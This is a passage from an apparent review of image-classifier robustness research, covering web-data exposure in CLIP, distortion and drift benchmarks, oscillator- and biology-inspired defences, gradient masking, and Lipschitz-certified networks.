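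### Removing images that resemble the test

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in a LAION collection of 400 million images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in LAION and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there. This correlation could arise because common kinds of sketch are also easier to classify, so the researchers removed the similar images and retrained the model.

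Their rule used the cosine similarity $s(t,x)$ between the CLIP embeddings of a test image $t$ and a training image $x$. They deleted every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)\quad\text{for at least one test image } t.$$

One experiment tested how much of CLIP's robustness comes from training images that closely match the test images. It started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, plus ImageNet's training images. For each test set, it then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than the closest image in ImageNet's training set was. Removing 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch lowered the accuracy of a newly trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from 50.2% to 44.8%, and removing 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered it from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy would be expected to reach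 only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches seem to explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But the rule left most drawings in place. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the rule removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics made up at least 7.9% of the collection before pruning and at least 6.4% after.

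They therefore removed the whole domain. After labelling 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand, they trained classifiers to separate photographs, which keep fine texture, from renditions, which flatten or simplify it. They set the classifiers to 98% precision, discarded doubtful images, and were left with 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which turned out to mix the two domains. Then they trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each of several collections of 57 million images. These are average accuracies on the cleaned tests, in per cent:

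| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample. Swapping in 13 million clear renditions restored the accuracy, even though the collection still lacked the many doubtful images, such as collages, that would have made it more varied. The loss of that variety therefore can't explain the drop. As the collections grew from 4 to 57 million images, the photograph-only model's accuracy stayed at around 0.4 times that of the random-sample model on most rendition sets, so there is no sign that more photographs would have closed the gap.

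The two studies are consistent because they removed different things from the training data. Removing near-copies of test images lowered CLIP's score on sketches by about 5 points, while removing the whole domain lowered scores by an average of about 22 points across seven rendition sets. The robustness that the first study attributed to broader properties of the data came largely from other drawings in the training set. A model that recognizes a sketched dog after training on sketched cats and photographed dogs has still generalized, though less far than the test's designers intended.

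Variety in the training data also seems to contribute to robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet (household objects photographed from odd angles), the photograph-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. In the 2023 study, deleting the training images closest to those three sets changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on each. A varied collection is therefore the most plausible source of CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs, although less similar photographs of the same kind remained in the training data.

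The 22-point difference on renditions arose with the network, the loss and the number of images all fixed, and it is several times the difference between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on ImageNet-R. Differences in pre-training data can therefore confound comparisons of architectures. If a web-trained transformer beats an ImageNet-trained CNN on drawings, its whole lead may come from having seen drawings. Both studies trained only ViT-B/32, so they don't show whether a CNN depends as much on such exposure.

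### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to avoid exposure is to keep the training data and change the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web images already include noise, blur and compression, so ImageNet-C no longer tests a web-trained model on anything new. They designed six artificial distortions that should hardly ever occur online:

- mosaics made of other pictures
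- shifted "glitch" strips
- bent vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other images
- a checkerboard of bright and dark cells

These are corruptions rather than natural shifts, but they address the same problem. The benchmark applies each one at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, about 131,000 images in all.

The new test is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections). A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence that exposure to the distortions matters. A huge ViT pre-trained on two billion LAION images averaged 57.3% on the benchmark. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, its average rose by some 30 points, to about 88%. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs in the same 16 classes fell from 99.8%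 to 99.2%, so clean accuracy did not reflect the improvement.

Web-scale pre-training did not guarantee good results on these images. A base-size ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k averaged 47.1%, while one pre-trained on LAION's two billion images averaged 36.4%, with nearly equal clean accuracy. The LAION model used 32-pixel patches and the other used 16-pixel patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. However, the huge LAION ViT slightly beat the best human observer (55.2%), and EVA, a giant ViT variant that learned by predicting masked parts of images from a different collection, reached 67.5%.

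### One architecture, several ways of pre-training

Fang and colleagues found no benefit from contrastive objectives on ImageNet. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, reached a more favourable conclusion about learning without labels. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually turn them into cartoons, tattoos or sculptures, or add snow, fog or dust. The benchmark has 14 such shifts and about 192,000 images.

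Their score is the relative corruption error from ImageNet-C, which divides a classifier's total rise in error under a shift by AlexNet's. A score of 0.7 means that the classifier's error grew by 70% as much as AlexNet's, so lower is better. For a ViT-B/16, the average scores were:

| Pre-training | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 0.926 |
| Supervised | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.722 |
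| MAE (reconstructing hidden patches) | ImageNet | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3 (matching altered copies) | ImageNet | 0.669 |
| DINO (matching altered copies) | ImageNet | 0.636 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that learning without labels improves robustness more than additional labelled data do. Their results support this for DINO and MoCo v3 but not for MAE, which did slightly worse than ImageNet-21k pre-training. All three methods used only ImageNet, so their gains over the supervised ViT can't come from extra images that resemble the test images. The way a network learns can therefore improve robustness without any new data.

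The supervised baseline may exaggerate the benefit of pre-training. DeiT3-B, a ViT-B/16 with a modern supervised recipe, scored 0.610 after training on ImageNet alone, better than every model in the table. Changing the training recipe for the same basic design made a difference of 0.316, more than any of the pre-training methods did. This may also explain why the benchmark's results differ from those of Fang and colleagues, who compared contrastive methods with the trend across many ImageNet models rather than with a single weak one.

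The same caution applies to the benchmark's ranking of architectures. VMamba, the state-space model, came first with 0.574, followed by DeiT3-B, ConvNeXt (0.686), ResNet-152 (0.790) and the original ViT. Dünkel and colleagues say that state-space models are more robust than transformers and CNNs. But VMamba leads DeiT3-B by only 0.036, while two recipes for a ViT differ by 0.316. The images are also synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that the generator's biases could affect the results.

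### A century of school portraits

Photographs also change over time because the world does. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, labelled male or female. They trained each network on all portraits up to a given year, tested it on that year and later years, and repeated this for every year with enough images. They measured decay as the average accuracy on the final training year minus the average accuracy on later years.

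They trained plain MLPs, CNNs, ResNets and ViTs from scratch, each in three sizes, with the same optimizer and five runs per network. They also took nine released encoders, froze their weights and trained only a linear output layer on the portraits. The table gives some of the results in per cent. Its last column, calculated from their figures, shows the decay divided by how far accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing.

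| Network | Final training year | Later years | Decay (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32 |
| Large ResNet | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35 |
| Large MLP | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35 |
| Small MLP | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37 |
| Large ViT | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44 |
| Frozen ConvNeXt-S | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31 |
| Frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39 |
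| Frozen DINOv3-S | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a strong inductive bias helps a network find the features that best separate the classes in one period, and that these features become outdated fastest. They think the frozen encoders rely on coarser features that last longer. The decay column is consistent with this explanation, but a network that starts at 66% accuracy can lose only 16 points before it reaches chance. The large CNN lost a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy than most of the other networks, and it was the most accurate on later years. By that measure, the results don't show that convolution makes a network fragile over time.

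The advantage of the frozen encoders also depends on the year. With training data up to 1944, the encoders decayed by an average of 21.4 points, more than the CNNs (16.7) and the ResNets (16.2).

Comparing the pre-trained encoders with the networks trained from scratch again confounds architecture with data. The encoders had between 22 and 93 million weights, and the other networks had at most 2.2 million. The encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet or much larger collections, with labels, captions or neither, and only their output layers were trained on the portraits. None of the nine encoders has a counterpart of the same design and size trained from scratch on the portraits, so the study can't isolate the effect of pre-training. Another problem is that an encoder pre-trained on recent photographs was probably exposed to the hairstyles and clothes of later decades, even when its output layer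 was trained only on portraits taken before 1945.

### How data size interacts with inductive bias

The portraits allow a comparison of architectures trained on little data. The three ViTs averaged between 60% and 66% on later years, and the three CNNs between 75% and 79%. The medium and large MLPs reached 73% despite having no spatial structure at all, so the ViTs' lack of built-in locality does not easily explain their lower accuracy. The shared optimizer and training schedule may have suited the ViTs badly.

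The original ViT fell behind a ResNet on clean accuracy when training images were scarce, and the experiments by Feuer and colleagues extend the question to shifted images. Their results for ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 on the 100 classes, in per cent, were:

| Training data | ResNet-50, clean | ViT-S/16, clean | ResNet-50, shifted | ViT-S/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JANuS, 0.12 million images | 87.0 | 71.3 | 42.4 | 25.6 |
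| JANuS, 0.24 million | 90.4 | 78.5 | 51.1 | 32.5 |
| JANuS, 1.2 million | 90.8 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 46.4 |
| JANuS, 2.4 million | 92.7 | 87.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 95.6 | 94.2 | 50.5 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 93.9 | 95.7 | 53.8 | 54.3 |

On JANuS, the ResNet leads the ViT by 13 to 19 points on shifted images. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, the two are level. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k adds 3.3 points to the ResNet and 6.9 to the ViT. As one would expect, the ViT gains more from additional data because it is less constrained. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had seen the same tendency on corrupted images.

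The number of images does not fully explain the ViT's deficit. With about 1.2 million images, the ViT trails by 19 points on JANuS but by 3 on ImageNet. ImageNet has ten times as many classes, and many JANuS labels come from automatic matching, so broader or cleaner supervision may help a ViT make up for the inductive bias it lacks. Differences in training recipe could also contribute.

Changes to the transformer can also compensate for limited data. On the smallest JANuS set, switching from the ViT to DeiT raised shifted accuracy from 25.6% to 29.2%, and GC-ViT, which modifies the attention mechanism, raised it to 39.5%, close to the ResNet's 42.4%. In Feuer and colleagues' survey of released models, by contrast, transformers took 60 of the top 100 places although CNNs were far more numerous, a result they attribute to such newer designs. Bai and colleagues had also found that DeiT-S did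 better than ResNet-50 when both were trained on ImageNet alone. The number of images at which transformers become more robust than CNNs depends on the training recipe and the details of the design.

The difference between families looks small at the largest scale and inconsistent across sizes. LAION-C tests a huge ViT and an extra-extra-large ConvNeXt, both pre-trained on LAION's two billion images and 88.6% accurate on ImageNet. On the distorted images, the ViT averaged 57.3% and the ConvNeXt 54.8%. Among base-size networks with the same pre-training data, the ConvNeXt averaged 42.3% and the ViT 36.4%, though that ViT used coarse 32-pixel patches and had lower clean accuracy.

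The huge ViT's clearest leads were on geometric shapes (64.4% against 52.2%) and on the checkerboard of bright and dark cells (88.2% against 77.4%). Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention and separate patches help transformers cope with uneven brightness. But the base-size ViT and ConvNeXt scored 54.0% and 54.2% on the checkerboard, so attention alone doesn't give transformers that advantage. The two larger networks also differed in fine-tuning, as the ViT had an extra stage on 12,000 ImageNet classes before the final stage on 1,000.

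## Networks designed to resist perturbations without adversarial training

Changing the architecture of an ordinary CNN or transformer usually changes its robustness by a few points, and without adversarial training all of these models score about 0% under AutoAttack at standard strengths. Some researchers instead design networks so that small perturbations should have little effect, train them without attacked images, and report accuracies under attack that rival those of adversarially trained models. If these results hold up, they are the best available evidence that architecture can make a model robust.

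The results are hard to verify because an attack that finds no harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The bound can be very loose if the design causes gradient masking, in which the network's gradients don't point towards nearby adversarial examples, so attacks that follow the gradients miss them. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on over 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robustness than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

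### How oscillatory neurons work

The Kuramoto model from physics describes how coupled oscillators synchronize. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) builds this model into a neural network called AKOrN. Each AKOrN neuron is a vector $x_i$ of length 1 with $N$ components, instead of the single number an ordinary neuron outputs. When $N=2$, the vector is fully described by its angle, like the hand of a clock.

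A convolutional layer first turns the image into an input $c_i$ for each oscillator. The network then repeats three operations:

1. It adds up the pull on each oscillator, $s_i = c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j$, which combines the input with the states of the neighbours. The coupling weights $J_{ij}$ are learned.
2. It projects the pull by removing the part that points along the oscillator itself: $\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}(s_i) = s_i - \langle s_i,x_i\rangle x_i$. What remains can only turn the oscillator.
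3. It moves the oscillator a short way in that direction and rescales it to length 1:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta_i}{\|x_i+\gamma\,\Delta_i\|_2}, \qquad \Delta_i = \Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}(s_i).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $\Omega_i$ is a learned matrix that makes the oscillator rotate on its own. The convolutional version for CIFAR-10 makes three such updates in each of three layers, with neighbourhoods 9, 7 and 5 positions wide. After each layer, a readout computes the lengths of weighted sums of oscillators. These lengths depend on the oscillators' relative directions and form the input to the next layer.

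Coupling might damp a perturbation because neighbours pull a disturbed oscillator back into line. For some symmetric couplings, Miyato and colleagues prove that the underlying dynamics never increase an energy that is low when coupled oscillators agree:

$$E = -\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}x_i^{\top}J_{ij}x_j - \sum_i c_i^{\top}x_i.$$

But they dropped the symmetry requirement because networks without it performed better, so the proof doesn't apply to the networks they tested. An adversary can also disturb a whole neighbourhood at once, and the neighbours may then pull an oscillator the wrong way.

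A simple calculation suggests that damping is at best part of the explanation. Take one oscillator at a small angle $\varphi$ from a fixed pull $s$, and ignore its own rotation. One update changes the angle to about

$$(1-\gamma\|s\|)\,\varphi \;\;\text{(with projection)}, \qquad \frac{\varphi}{1+\gamma\|s\|} \;\;\text{(without)}.$$

The angle always shrinks without projection, but with projection it shrinks only if $\gamma\|s\|$ is below 2. Above that, the oscillator overshoots by more than its original error. This kind of damping doesn't seem to explain the network's robustness, because when Miyato and colleagues removed the projection, accuracy under attack fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%.

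The calculation leaves out how neighbours respond. It also leaves out oscillators that start far from the direction they are pulled in, where rescaling without projection can magnify small differences. So it doesn't rule out real stability. But oscillators that keep overshooting could also produce erratic gradients, which would make the network hard to attack without making it robust. Miyato and colleagues show two-dimensional oscillators fluctuating noisily between updates.

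### What the oscillators and the pre-training contribute

On CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255, the convolutional AKOrN reached 88.91% clean accuracy and 58.91% under AutoAttack. Miyato and colleagues also trained a control with the same filter sizes, number of channels and learning rate, but with ordinary repeated convolutions instead of the oscillators. It reached 93.46% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The control is much more similar to AKOrN than a standard ResNet is, so the comparison suggests that the oscillators caused the difference. They gave no similar advantage on the most severe common corruptions, where AKOrN scored 83.0% and the control 83.6%.

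In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, combined AKOrN with self-supervised pre-training and called the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). The pre-training method, X-PhiNet, teaches a network to predict its representation of one altered view of an image from another view. Both pre-training and fine-tuning used CIFAR-10 and lasted 400 passes over the data. The attack was the randomized version of AutoAttack, intended for networks whose output involves chance. OPL needs it because its oscillators start from random states. Accuracies in per cent were:

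| Network | X-PhiNet pre-training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| AKOrN | no | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| AKOrN | yes (OPL) | 86.81 | 76.63 |

The last figure is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76. It exceeds the 73.71% of a leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench, although the two results come from different versions of AutoAttack. OPL used about 1/358 of that network's training compute.

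Pre-training adds 11.65 points to AKOrN and takes 0.14 from the ResNet, so the interaction is

$$I = (76.63-64.98)-(0.17-0.31) = 11.79.$$

Switching from ResNet-50 to AKOrN adds 64.67 points without pre-training and 76.46 with it. On these figures, about 65 points come from the architecture however the gap is divided. The other 12 appear only when AKOrN is combined with pre-training, so the oscillators don't account for all of OPL's score, and the results don't show that X-PhiNet makes networks robust by itself. The ResNet's score is also so close to zero that pre-training may have given it a small benefit that only a weaker attack would reveal.

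The gain from pre-training is also hard to isolate, because OPL used more than three times the training compute of AKOrN alone, and the table has no AKOrN that spent the extra compute on labelled training. Robustness depends on the pre-training method too. After 400 passes of pre-training with SimSiam, another self-supervised method, AKOrN scored 74.80% under attack. With a third method, BYOL, it scored 46.15%, well below AKOrN with no pre-training.

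Robustness also depends on the design of the oscillators. Raising their dimension from 2 to 4 increased OPL's clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut its accuracy under attack to 0.03%. Miyato and colleagues had already seen accuracy under attack fall from 51.56% to 0.00% with the same change in a version that also used attention. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators have to align at a single angle, while four-dimensional ones have enough freedom to carry a perturbation and stay aligned. Nobody has tested this directly, and the comparison also changes the number of oscillators. With the number of channels fixed at 128, doubling the dimension halves the oscillators at each location from 64 to 32.

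Two runs with two-dimensional oscillators are more worrying. Habibi and colleagues list identical settings for both, but one scored 75.85% under attack and the other 30.13%, with clean accuracies of 87.91% and 89.61%. Either some unlisted setting differed or training sometimes produces a much less robust model. If training is the cause, the architecture makes high scores under attack possible but doesn't ensure them.

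### VOneNet and its simulated visual cortex

VOneNet (Dapello et al., 2020) replaces a CNN's first layers with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. The model's filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations. Their weights stay fixed during training and follow distributions measured in macaques. The model then applies nonlinear functions based on two types of cortical cell and adds noise that increases with the strength of the response, as in real neurons.

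The original study reported robustness comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, found that this held only for attacks about one-sixteenth of the standard strength. They put the front end on a small CNN and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the standard strength of 8/255. They also tried a front end of wavelets, standard mathematical filters that need no data from monkeys, followed by plain Gaussian noise. For the noisy networks, the AutoAttack column shows results for the randomized version of the attack.

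| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet front end, neuron-like noise | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| VOneNet front end, no noise | 64.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet front end, Gaussian noise | 50.83 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
| Wavelet front end, no noise | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Small CNN, adversarially trained | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

At this strength, VOneNet's accuracy under PGD was slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. Su and Kempe still count this as a small real benefit, since an undefended CNN scores zero. Both front ends lose nearly all their robustness without the noise. Noise alone isn't enough, since adding it after a layer of random fixed filters left accuracy under PGD close to zero. For the wavelets, the noise lowers clean accuracy by 26 points.

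The difference between the two attack columns also matters for OPL. AutoAttack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than PGD did, as expected from a stronger test suite. The two noisy networks, however, were 17 to 18 points more accurate under randomized AutoAttack than under PGD. VOneNet would have rated slightly above the adversarially trained network if only the randomized suite had been run.

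Fixed front ends may be more useful against common corruptions. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports that adding a simulated retina in front of the cortex model improved robustness to corruptions beyond the cortex model's own gains. This held for each of two CNNs placed behind them.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 design, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, also takes some inspiration from biology. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several intermediate layers each score the classes. The idea is that a perturbation that works at one resolution or fools one layer may fail at the others.

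A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that one overconfident layer can't dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it gives each class the third-highest of its adjusted scores, so a class needs support from several layers to be chosen.

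Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the design with its released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
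| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Stronger attacks adapted to the design | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The 72% came from a larger model that wasn't public, so the drop from 61.8% to 10.9% is the fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high earlier scores to gradient masking caused by the noise and CrossMax. Fort found that a bug in their first report had allowed perturbations larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

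One argument for the design was that its perturbations looked meaningful. Altering a blank image to push the network's output towards "cat" produced cat-like features, an effect researchers had already seen in robust models. The re-evaluation shows that a network can have this property but very little robustness. This weakens similar evidence for AKOrN, whose adversarial examples Miyato and colleagues describe as interpretable.

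### Robust, or only hard to attack?

A network can be accurate under one attack because it is robust, meaning that most images have no harmful perturbations within the limit, or because the attack's search misses the ones that exist. Accuracy under that attack alone doesn't show which is true, but some checks can expose a weak search.

One way to check an attack is to run it on a network known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues altered the final layer of Ensemble Everything Everywhere so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack used in the original evaluation found only 60% of them, so its failures on the unaltered network were weak evidence of robustness. Another check is to remove the limit on perturbation size, since an attacker who can change an image without restriction should always succeed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security*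 (2022) treats accuracy that stays above zero in this test as a sign of gradient masking.

Attacks that don't use gradients can also help detect gradient masking, but the randomized version of AutoAttack includes none. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end that lost only a few points of accuracy under PGD, although an attack that worked around the masking succeeded almost every time. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) deliberately used an oscillatory design with steep gradients to make attacks on spiking networks less effective.

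As one of several checks on OPL, Habibi and colleagues trained a variant whose oscillators start from a fixed state. It scored 76.81% under attack and 85.25% on clean images, so random starting states are probably not why the attack fails. But they appear to have used randomized AutoAttack here too, even though a deterministic network can be tested with the standard version, which includes a search that needs no gradients. The repeated oscillator updates could still mislead the gradient attacks.

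The random version's accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, close to its accuracy under AutoAttack. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy was 81.81%, so gradients gave the attacker some useful information.

The transfer test is less reassuring. Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples for an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested OPL on them. OPL's accuracy fell to 70.59%, 6 points lower than under an attack with full access to OPL, and they accept that stronger attacks may lower it further. AKOrN without pre-training showed the usual pattern, with higher accuracy under transfer (67.05%) than under direct attack (64.98%).

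Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest result is the one to use. That is 70.59% for OPL and 64.98% for AKOrN. With these figures, the measured benefit of pre-training shrinks from 11.65 points to 5.61, and OPL falls behind the leading adversarially trained network. The published checks do not include a problem with a known answer or perturbations of unlimited size. OPL may well keep some real robustness, as it also withstands random noise better than a ResNet. But Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences other than adversarial training "all end up broken without exception", and there is little reason to expect OPL to be different until someone tests it with an attack adapted to the oscillators.

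### Networks with a provable guarantee

A mathematical limit on a network's sensitivity avoids the problem of weak attacks. Let $F$ be the function that turns an image into a list of class scores. It has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image $x$ and perturbation $\delta$. Suppose the network predicts class $y$, and let the margin $m$ be the difference between its score and the next highest. To change the prediction, a perturbation has to close the gap between $y$ and some other class $j$. That gap is the product of the score list with a vector that has 1 at position $y$, −1 at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap can change by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

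$$\|\delta\|_2 < r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for other ways of measuring perturbations. The guarantee needs only one ordinary pass because the network computes the scores anyway.

If the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.8 and $L=1$, the margin is 1.2 and the certified radius is $1.2/\sqrt2\approx0.85$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4\epsilon$. If the values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers every perturbation of up to about $3.9/255$ per value, but not the usual $8/255$.

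Most standard networks without attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but a useful guarantee needs a small, known one. The constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. With 20 layers that each have a constant of 1.5, the bound is about 3,300, and the radius in the example shrinks to less than 0.0003. Designers therefore usually build every layer with a constant of at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are a common choice because they preserve a vector's length, which keeps the bound tight through many layers.

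These restrictions rule out many standard components. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid both attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and convolution. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between positions by shifting some channels one step in each direction, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

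The guarantee reduces clean accuracy. If two images of different classes lie a distance $d$ apart, a network with $L=1$ can give them margins that add up to at most $\sqrt2\,d$, so it can't sharply separate images that look alike. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet. Most had no more than 32 million weights, and gains from making them larger soon levelled off.

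LipNeXt has versions with 1 to 2 billion weights, and its results kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. LipNeXt also improved clean accuracy over previous methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that earlier Lipschitz networks lost some accuracy because the models were small and training was inefficient. But a Euclidean radius of 1 is still modest. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, it covers changes of only about $0.66/255$ to every colour value, compared with the $4/255$ usual for adversarially trained ImageNet models.

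*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to certified robustness under Euclidean perturbations. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It can use any classifier, so its robustness doesn't come from a particular architecture. Its guarantee holds with high probability, and it needs far more computation per image.

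The robustness of a Lipschitz network depends on training as well as architecture. The architecture fixes $L$, but training determines the margins, and a network with tiny margins has certificates too small to matter. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, as Brau and colleagues stress, and a wrong prediction can be stable too. Certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack, whereas the only proven lower bound for OPL is zero.

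## How to measure intrinsic robustness under control

An attack or a certificate measures the robustness of one trained network. To find out how much the architecture contributed, researchers have to train other networks that differ from the first in one known respect, and repeat the comparison under several kinds of training. No published study seems to have done all of this for image classifiers, but some recent ones have done parts of it.

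### What to estimate

The robustness $R(a,d,r)$ of architecture $a$ with pre-training $d$ and recipe $r$ also depends on the random seed $s$, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. With the seed included, it becomes $R(a,d,r,s)$. In one training setting, the effect of replacing architecture $a_0$ with $a_1$ is the average difference over seeds:

$$\tau(d,r) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[R(a_1,d,r,s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[R(a_0,d,r,s)\big].$$

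This effect can change sign between settings, as it did twice when Singh and colleagues changed the starting weights and the augmentation. An experimenter therefore has to choose between three main options for the settings.

Training every network from scratch on the target dataset shows what an architecture contributes without pre-training. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) did this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* to rule out differences in pre-training. They compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which model what the images of each class look like and choose the class that best explains a new image. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, the generative classifier scored 90.8% and the best ordinary one scored 78.3%.

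However, the architecture changed along with the training objective. The generative classifier was a U-Net (a CNN that outputs an image) with 395 million weights, and the smallest ordinary classifier was a ResNet-50 with 26 million. The researchers found that enlarging the ResNet didn't help on another of their test sets, but even their largest ResNet was much smaller than the U-Net. Their experiment on text kept the same network and changed only the objective. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of comments rose from 35.7% to 61.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

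Comparing architectures after identical pre-training instead tests which one makes better use of that particular kind of pre-training. Different architectures can't share all their weights, so "identical" has to mean the same images, objective and amount of training. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, come close to this. They trained several networks of about 86 million weights to reproduce the features of one teacher, Meta's DINOv3, on one set of unlabelled photographs, then froze each network and trained only a linear output layer. An ordinary ViT reached 82.30% accuracy on ImageNet, a version whose patches exchange information only through 64 intermediary vectors reached 82.18%, and the weakest alternative reached 79.12%.

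A robustness test could use the same design, but the teacher would need to be chosen carefully because results with one teacher might not hold for another. The teacher in that design is a ViT, which may favour students with a similar architecture, and students may also copy some of the teacher's robustness.

The third option is to average over several pre-training conditions and recipes:

$$\bar\tau = \sum_{d,r} w_{d,r}\,\tau(d,r), \qquad \sum_{d,r} w_{d,r} = 1.$$

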